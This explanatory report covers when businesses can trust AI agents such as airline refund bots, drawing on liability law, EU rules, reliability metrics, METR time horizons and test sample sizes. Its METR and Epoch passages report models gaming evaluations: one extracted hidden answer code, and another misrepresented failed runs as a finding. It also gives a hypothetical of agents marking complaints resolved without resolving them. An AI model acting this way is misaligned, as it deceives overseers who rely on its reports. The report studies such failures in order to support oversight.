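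Errors that affect many cases at once can cause a large, sudden loss even when the average cost is low. An agent that gets a random 1% of ticket refunds wrong costs the airline $800 a day on average. An agent that is perfect for 99 days and then misreads a new fare rule, getting all 40 refunds wrong on the hundredth, has the same error rate and average cost, but loses $80,000 in a day. A daily cap on total refunds limits the loss. Having a second agent check the first may not, because agents built on the same model tend to fail together, as Pan and colleagues report. If each misses 5% of errors, the pair could miss far more than the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent.

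The rule also leaves out harm to people outside the company unless somebody includes it. When the agent wrongly refuses a $60 refund, the airline keeps $60 that it owes. That makes *L* negative for the airline, so the rule would never recommend checking refusals. Counting the customer's loss corrects this when the harm is financial, but some harm can't be undone or sensibly priced, such as a passenger missing a funeral because the agent cancelled their booking by mistake.

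In principle, the rule can handle these cases with a larger *L*, but the company would be multiplying an invented loss by the probability of an event it has never observed, so it could get almost any answer it wanted. A fixed limit is cruder but doesn't depend on either number. Examples are a spending cap, a ban on certain operations, a delay before a deletion becomes permanent, and a requirement for human approval whatever the expected cost.

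Fixed limits also have drawbacks. A $500 cap on refunds sends every legitimate $2,000 claim to a member of staff. That is a good reason to apply such limits only to the entries that need them, and not to the baggage refunds.

### Legal limits on automated decisions

For some decisions, the law requires human involvement regardless of what the calculations show. The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as contractual necessity or the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on either of these exceptions must still let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and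 contest the decision.

Refusing someone a loan or a job clearly falls within Article 22. Refusing to refund a baggage fee probably doesn't, and refusing to refund a $2,000 ticket is a less clear case. Requiring a person's approval can take a decision outside the article, but a company would be unwise to rely on this if its staff approve whatever the agent proposes.

Article 22 still applies in its original form. The European Commission has proposed loosening it, and EDRi (2026), a digital-rights group, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text circulating in the Council, where member state governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the change. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council agreed its position in October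 2026 and now has to negotiate with the Parliament, so the final wording could still differ.

The EU AI Act's human-oversight duties for systems it classes as high-risk, by contrast, do not apply yet. Providers will have to design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and organisations using them will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and essential services. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

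An agent on the market before the relevant date will come under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although agents intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Because companies update agents often, many may soon lose this exemption. Most refund agents will never be high-risk under the Act, but they must meet its transparency rules, which include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, confirms that these rules have applied since August 2, 2026.

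### Who answers for what the agent does

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to give the reduced fare.

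Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called the claim "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. The tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

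A more recent German case had a similar outcome. A chatbot run by Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company, falsely told visitors that its two managing directors were specialist doctors. The company's own web pages had never said so, according to the judgment published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, according to *A chatbot gone astray*, an account by the law firm Härting. The court allowed an appeal. In June another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. It rejected the defence that users can check for themselves (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026).

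DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers, even if the companies took care. *Moffatt* doesn't quite support that. The tribunal asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and the airline offered no information about how the chatbot worked. A company with good test records might do better. The ruling is also a weak guide to what higher courts will decide, because it comes from a small-claims tribunal.

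A Chinese court reached a different result from *Moffatt* in January 2026. A general-purpose chatbot had invented a university campus, insisted that it existed and promised the user ¥100,000 if it was wrong. *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim, holding that the promise did not bind the provider and that an error does not create liability without fault. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Chinese company had supplied a general tool, whereas Air Canada had put its chatbot in front of customers to answer questions about the airline.

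These cases are all about statements. For agents that act, the most important ruling so far is probably the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, about an agent that shops on Amazon for its users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that in August the court lifted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, the agent's maker, because the user, rather than Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers under the federal computer-fraud law. The decision does not settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. But under the same reasoning, a business that sends an agent into another company's systems should expect to be treated as the one accessing them.

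DLA Piper notes that a 2025 California law, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault. In Britain, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), holds a business responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. For refund agents, the CMA wants someone with appropriate experience to review exchanges with customers regularly, which is a much lighter demand than approving every refund.

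Liability shifts only part of the harm in the inventory's "who bears it" row from customers to the company. Moffatt waited 15 months for C$812, and many customers would have given up. If one wronged customer in ten claims successfully, about a tenth of the harm will appear in the company's accounts, so a company that sets *L* from its legal costs will review too little.

Contracts should have their own entry in the description of the decision. *Artificial acceptance*, an analysis by the British law firm Cripps, argues that a business will generally be bound by terms its AI system accepts, even if nobody there has read them, provided the seller took reasonable steps to disclose them. Sixth Tone reports that the Hangzhou court refused to enforce a chatbot's promise partly because the developer had never authorised it to make commitments on the company's behalf. A company that gives an agent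 a payment card and tells it to book hotels would find it much harder to argue that it hadn't authorised the agent to make commitments.

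## Measuring whether the agent is reliable

Whether human review pays for itself depends on how often the agent is wrong, and the airline's 1% error rate was only an assumption. Testing can measure the actual rate. But the airline can't tell from an error rate alone whether the agent fails on the same cases every time, whether an oddly worded request or a slow database makes it fail more often, whether it gives any warning, or how much damage its failures do.

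In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Rabanser and colleagues measure these properties separately as consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They took the four dimensions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have to show more than good average performance. By "safety" they mean only how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how serious the results are. They leave out deliberate attacks, so an agent could score well on all four dimensions and still obey instructions hidden in a malicious email.

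All twelve of their metrics run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best score.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent uses each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in the sequence of actions |
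| | Resources | Falls from 1 towards 0 as cost, time and similar quantities vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data fields have new names or formats |
| | Prompts | The same ratio when requests have new wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
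| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity in tasks where it does break one |

### Two agents with the same accuracy

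Suppose agent A always solves the same nine of ten tasks and always fails the tenth, while agent B solves each task 90% of the time. Both have an average accuracy of 90%. The outcome-consistency formula scores a task 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. All of A's tasks score 1, so A's consistency is 1. Each of B's tasks scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, so B's consistency is 0.64.

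The difference is larger when the agents repeat the same task. A still has a 90% chance of solving a randomly chosen task eight times in a row, because it solves each task either every time or never. B's chance is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Researchers call this measure pass^k, with *k* = 8 here. They also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and B's pass@8 is almost 100%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate eight versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. An airline can't issue a refund eight times and keep the best attempt, so it should prefer the stricter pass^k, which Pan and colleagues also recommend.

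A is usually easier to manage, like the refund agent that failed only on gift-card orders, but B's errors may be easier to remove. If three copies of B each propose a yes-or-no decision and the airline follows the majority, its decisions will be right about 97% of the time, provided the copies make mistakes independently. Voting doesn't help with A, because all three copies make the same mistake. The airline can use voting only if the copies propose decisions without carrying them out, because three live refund attempts might pay the customer three times.

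The consistency score means little without the accuracy figure next to it. An agent that fails every task gets a perfect 1. If an agent goes from always failing a hard task to solving it half the time, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0. Testing each task only five times, as Rabanser and colleagues did, also makes an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is. B's measured score would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

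The metrics for actions matter most to auditors. Suppose a refund agent checks a customer's identity before paying on Monday, but pays another customer before checking on Tuesday. The mix of actions is the same on both days and both customers may receive the right amount, so only the metric for the order of actions would reveal the problem.

### Warnings before a failure

An agent that solves 90% of tasks normally and 72% when some of its tools fail has a fault-robustness score of 0.8. This ratio can mislead when agents have different normal success rates. An agent that drops from 50% to 45% scores 0.9, but it solves fewer tasks than the first agent in both conditions.

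The predictability metrics use the agent's stated confidence. To measure calibration, testers group tasks by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its actual success rate. If the agent is 80% confident about a group of tasks, it should solve about 80% of them. Calibration alone isn't enough for deciding which cases to check. An agent that states 90% confidence in every decision and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone find the 10% of decisions that are wrong.

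Discrimination measures whether the agent is less confident about the cases it gets wrong. The airline's plan to review only doubtful baggage refunds depends on this. With 300 refunds a day and a 1% error rate, the agent makes three errors a day. Reviews were worth their cost in a group where 6% of refunds were wrong. To match that rate, the 30 refunds with the lowest confidence would have to contain an average of 1.8 of the three errors. An agent with poor discrimination would spread its errors more evenly across confidence levels, and the airline would do better to review none of these refunds.

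Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination, as their single measure of predictability. The agent that always states 90% confidence scores 0.91, which looks excellent even though its confidence can't separate good decisions from bad ones. A company that plans to review only some decisions should look at discrimination on its own.

A reliability test should also measure the agent's confidence before it acts. In the study, agents rated their confidence after finishing each task, which would be too late to stop a refund. A refund agent would have to give its rating before the tool call that moves the money, so the test should use a version of the agent that does this.

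Test designers must also decide how to score an agent that stops and asks for help. Pan and colleagues count this as reliable behaviour if the agent has detected that it lacks support for a conclusion. A test that counts every request for help as a failure would favour an agent that guesses. However, an agent that passes every case to staff completes none itself, so the company should report both the share of cases passed on and the agent's accuracy on the rest.

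### Why safety stays out of the average

To compare agents, Rabanser and colleagues average the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall reliability score. They report safety separately, using a classical definition of risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity, given a violation)

A violation is a breach of a rule set in advance, such as exposing personal data or charging the wrong amount. Violations of low, medium and high severity score 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and a task's severity is the score of its worst violation.

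Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the average because catastrophic violations are rare and an average would hide them. They treat safety as a hard constraint instead, so good scores on other dimensions cannot offset any decline in it. Suppose an agent averages 0.75 on the other three dimensions, behaves safely in 99% of tasks and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%. Its safety score is 0.99, and including that score would raise its overall result from 0.75 to 0.81 despite the catastrophic failures.

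But the safety score is still an average. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. On the scale, a high-severity violation is only four times as bad as a low-severity one, but deleting a booking database could cost an airline thousands of times as much as overpaying a baggage refund. A company should therefore read each serious violation before it considers the score.

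### How 15 models performed

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds, booking changes and cancellations. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues had already found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the answer key.

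Each agent attempted each task five times. Where the model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls random variation in output, to zero. They also reworded each request in five ways, changed the format of data and tool interfaces, and injected faults into tools with a 20% probability. Another language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

Over these two years of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but outcome consistency remained low. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose similar types of action each time but in a different order. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

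Most agents coped well with failing tools and reformatted data, but some did much worse when a request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". This is strange, since a failed database connection seems like a bigger obstacle than a change of wording. A company can easily miss the problem if its own engineers write all the test requests.

Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and most violations were of low or medium severity. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which matters for an airline that might choose refunds as an agent's first task because they seem routine.

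Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between attempts. The formula could also partly explain the result, because a small model that fails the hard tasks every time gets a perfect consistency score on them. The researchers' separate finding about repeated attempts is more worrying for a buyer, because it concerns tasks that the agents could solve.

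Almost all agents scored better on predictability and safety when the researchers removed the flawed τ-bench tasks. An agent that correctly solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. A company that writes its own tests could also get an answer key wrong and reject an agent that was ready, so it should check the key before blaming the agent.

These scores may not hold for an agent that a company buys now. They come from two benchmarks, each run with one harness, and a language model judged the violations. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, so newer agents may well be more consistent.

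The test procedure is easier to reuse than the scores. An airline could take past baggage claims with known correct outcomes and run the agent on each one several times in a test copy of its systems. It could then reword the claims as real customers would write them, make the payment tool time out, and check the traces for forbidden actions. It would need separate results for ticket refunds, and enough cases to support any error rate it reports.

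### Whether reliability follows capability

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that capable enough agents will be reliable anyway. Arithmetic partly supports this for outcome consistency, because an agent with average accuracy *a* must have a consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)². At 90% accuracy the minimum is 0.64, which is Agent B's score, and at 99% accuracy it is 0.96.

Some evidence supports the objection too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced time horizons, attributes agents' growing ability to complete long tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Rabanser and colleagues themselves found that calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with model size.

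But the arithmetic applies only to a fixed set of tasks. Companies tend to give better agents harder work, so an agent's accuracy on the work it does may stay around 90% even as its capability grows. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety, because an agent that is right 99% of the time could still delete the database in the remaining 1%. Greater capability probably brings greater reliability on many tasks, but a company can't tell from a capability score whether its own task is one of them.

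### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how capability is growing, and they depend heavily on the chosen success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has an agent attempt each task six times. It then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

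A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can safely run alone. Someone deciding how much autonomy to give an agent can easily confuse the two. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the 50% time horizon of leading models at around 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and concluded that capabilities were still rising fast but becoming harder to measure.

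Horizons at 80% success have been much shorter than those at 50%. A forum comment in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's first estimates in February 2026 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and just over one hour at 80%, although METR corrected its calculations in March.

Even 80% is far too low for most unsupervised refunds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and the result would be sensitive to any broken ones. Extending a curve of METR's type through GPT-5's two published points gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but that number is too uncertain to use. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for an AI hardly changes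 between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, so the curve's shape is doubtful in this range. Still, the calculation suggests that a 50% horizon of several hours implies little about near-perfect performance.

An agent with a 50% success rate could be like A or like B, and METR's data show a mixture of the two. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and varied on the rest. If it had had a random 50% chance of success on every attempt, its chance of solving a given task eight times in a row would have been 0.4%. If it can always solve the tasks it always solved in testing, its chance of solving a randomly chosen task eight times in a row was at least a third. A company that could identify those tasks in advance could use the agent for them long before its average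 success rate looked acceptable.

METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. If METR is right, agents are quickly becoming reliable on short tasks, and a restriction that made sense last year may now be excessive. The trend seems solid, as ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for uncertainty in human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

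The individual horizons are much less certain because, according to the same analysis, a systematic error in human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval partly to the shortage of very long tasks. The harder tasks in the November update help address that shortage.

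Cheating is another source of error. METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to exploit the test. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication, but had little reason to want that finding included. A business that scores an agent by the number of complaints marked "resolved" could have the same problem, because the agent might learn to mark complaints as resolved without resolving them.

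### Results on real work

METR's main tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR has found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The November update therefore included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

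The research institute Epoch AI tested agents on work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. The researchers consider this a failure because they would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was studying.

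Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's own capabilities index. Epoch's tests are closer to ordinary office work than METR's, but the results come from one small organisation with particular tastes in charts and research.

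Epoch's average would also have been a poor reason to keep agents away from all its work. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. That success rate is good enough when somebody will look at the chart before publication, but it would be too low for payments that nobody checks.

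OpenAI found similar variation between tasks when it measured how coding agents are speeding up its own research (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). An average success rate across all this work would be too low for the checks and far too high for the inference code.

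Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data contradict forecasts built on METR's horizons. One extrapolation puts the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the horizon for Google, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

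Naam is right that success on tidy tasks is weak evidence about messy ones. However, the 26.7 hours is a projection from a capabilities index, not a METR measurement. Real requests can also be impossible, an objection that Naam addresses. If more than a fifth of a company's requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could not reach 80% success, however short the tasks were. An airline can handle this by identifying which requests were possible, measuring the agent on those, and checking that it recognises the rest as impossible.

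### Long tasks and shared mistakes

An agent with a low error rate per step can still fail often on a long task. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing 50 steps correctly is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. To have a 90% chance of completing all 50, the agent could make a mistake only about once in 475 steps.

This calculation assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. If it notices and repairs four out of five, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and its chance of completing the 50 steps rises to about 90%. That would fit the explanation that time horizons are growing partly because agents adapt to their mistakes. But recovery works only when the mistake is reversible. A coding agent can rewrite a faulty function after a test fails, but a refund agent can't always get back money it sent to the wrong customer.

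The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose nine runs in ten are flawless and the tenth goes wrong at one step in ten, perhaps because the agent misread the request at the start. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but about 90% of runs finish without a mistake. A company should therefore measure success on whole tasks directly, because multiplying the success rates of individual steps could give a badly wrong estimate.

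When one agent checks another, it is likely to miss the mistakes they share. Suppose two agents each get 2% of refund decisions wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on the same decision only 0.04% of the time. But if three-quarters of each agent's mistakes come from an ambiguous rule that both misread, they will both be wrong at least 1.5% of the time, nearly 40 times as often. This is a danger when both agents are built on the same model, because they have the same training and are likely to share such misreadings.

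Using a different model to check the first agent's work may help, though it could still misread the same ambiguous rule. The checker would do better with information that the first agent didn't have. Pan and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi which implies that, without new information, a chain of agents can't outperform a single ideal decision-maker with the same starting information. For example, a checker adds little by rereading the first agent's summary of a claim, but it may discover that the customer has already had a refund if it looks up the original payment.

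## How much testing is enough

"The agent gets 99% of refunds right" is too vague to rely on. Pan and colleagues require a reliability claim to state what counts as a failure, the operating conditions and the evidence. The airline might say that its agent pays the wrong amount on fewer than 1% of baggage-fee claims when customers write in English and the payment system is working. Its evidence would be that the agent made no errors on 300 randomly chosen past claims. This wording makes clear that the reliability claim doesn't cover wrongful refusals, customers who write in French, or ticket refunds. The reliability claim also lapses when the airline changes the model, the instructions or a tool, because the evidence then comes from a different system.

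The 300 claims have to be new to the agent. If engineers test it on them, fix the errors and run the same claims again, a clean second result mostly shows that they fixed those errors. *READY or Not* (2026) sets out a procedure for qualifying business agents that avoids a similar problem with human review. The company chooses and freezes its rules for when a person steps in before it tests the agent and its reviewers on cases it has held back.

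### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails at a true rate *p* and its test runs are independent. The chance that all *n* runs succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs if none fail, and more if any do.

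| Errors in the test | Runs needed to show a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this agent's rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what the airline had reason to believe before the test.

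*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to public safety tests for language models. A model that produces no harmful output on 520 prompts has an upper bound of 0.57% on its harm rate, or about 1 in 174. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would still pass 59% of the time. Kaur argues that such tests still have value, because a model with a 1% harm rate would pass only 0.5% of the time.

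The airline can now work out how much testing it needs before it drops human review. Reviewing baggage refunds paid for itself only if the agent's error rate was above about 4.8%, and 62 test cases without an error would show that the rate is below that. For ticket refunds the break-even rate was 0.14%, so the airline would need about 2,100 cases without an error.

A test that allows no errors often rejects good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 1% is well below the baggage threshold, but it has a 46% chance of making at least one error in 62 cases. If the airline tests 131 cases and allows two errors, it has the same protection against a bad agent, and the good agent passes 86% of the time. The airline should choose the number of cases and permitted errors before it starts, so that it isn't tempted to keep testing until the result looks right.

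### When the agent makes some errors

An agent that gets 15 of 500 cases wrong has an observed error rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8% to 4.9%. If the airline requires a rate below 4%, it can't yet tell whether the agent meets the requirement. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, has a separate verdict, "inconclusive", for such cases. In its example, an agent needs a pass rate of 85%, but after 50 trials the lower end of the interval is 78.9%.

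Testing more cases may settle the question. If the agent got 60 of 2,000 cases wrong, the interval would narrow to about 2.3% to 3.8%, below the limit. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many cases. *CORE-RL* (2026) points out that the number of tests needed grows rapidly as the observed rate approaches the limit. If the agent's error rate is very close to the limit, the airline may do better to keep a person involved than to pay for thousands more tests.

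### Repeated runs and similar cases

Running 100 tasks five times produces 500 results, but they are worth fewer than 500 independent cases, because an agent that misreads a claim on the first run will probably misread it on the second. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of results by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the 500 results are worth about 167 independent cases. If none of the 500 showed a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.8%, compared with 0.6% for 500 independent cases. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly where it matters.

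Running the same tasks more times soon does little to make the estimated error rate more precise. With a correlation of 0.5, the 100 tasks could never be worth more than 200 independent cases, even if the airline ran each one a thousand times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when language models rated the same item ten times, so the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The correlation may differ for agent tasks, so the airline would have to measure its own. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which studied coding problems, recommends running each problem two or three times as a pilot, then using most of the remaining budget for new problems. Repeated runs are still the only way to measure consistency.

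Different tasks can also be too similar to count as independent tests. If testers write 500 claims from 20 templates, and claims from the same template have a correlation of only 0.1, the set provides about as much information as 147 independent cases. Events in real use cluster too. Pan and colleagues analysed 224 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when Waymo's test cars left autonomous mode. When they assumed the events were independent, the data suggested a slight improvement per mile, but after correcting for the extra variation they could not distinguish the trend from zero.

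All these calculations also assume that the test cases resemble the agent's real work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) bases its sample sizes on cases chosen at random from a model of the operating conditions, and notes that existing test cases often have a different distribution. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The difference is partly deliberate, since the prompts imitate attacks, but a clean result on them doesn't set an upper bound on failures in ordinary use. The airline can largely avoid the problem by drawing cases at random from its own recent records instead of asking staff to recall them, since staff will tend to remember the strange ones.

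### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers encountered the limits of testing long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours, so testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

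Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nobody has any other reason to trust it, it has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Other evidence helps less than people expect. Suppose a supplier's last ten projects all met their reliability targets. The formula they use, which assumes no earlier knowledge of the supplier, gives the eleventh project an 11/12 chance of doing the same, or about 92%, which would be a poor basis for giving an agent access to a production database.

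American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Showing with 95% confidence and 80% power that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock also point out that if the cars are safer but the test fails to show it, people will go on dying in crashes that the cars would have avoided.

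A refund agent is much easier to test than a car, because the airline can run many copies in parallel on old claims. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if each test takes a tenth of a second, their reliability target requires 1.1 million years of testing for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that receives an input a month. Testing the 2,100 ticket cases is therefore feasible, and an airline that handles 40 refunds a day would collect that many in under eight weeks.

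But speed doesn't help once the airline runs out of real cases. The airline would need three million clean cases, about 205 years of refunds, to show that the agent makes a catastrophic error less than once in a million ticket refunds. It could generate artificial claims instead. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but say that the main doubts are then about the simulation and the program that decides which answers are correct. If that program can't detect the catastrophic error, three million clean results are weak evidence that the agent doesn't make it.

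### Testing under dangerous conditions

Random test cases rarely include the conditions most likely to cause serious harm. Suppose the payment system times out on one ticket refund in 1,000, and the agent responds by paying twice 10% of those times. It makes this error once in 10,000 refunds, so a test of 3,000 random refunds has a 74% chance of missing it. If testers force a timeout in every run, they have a 96% chance of seeing the error within 30 runs.

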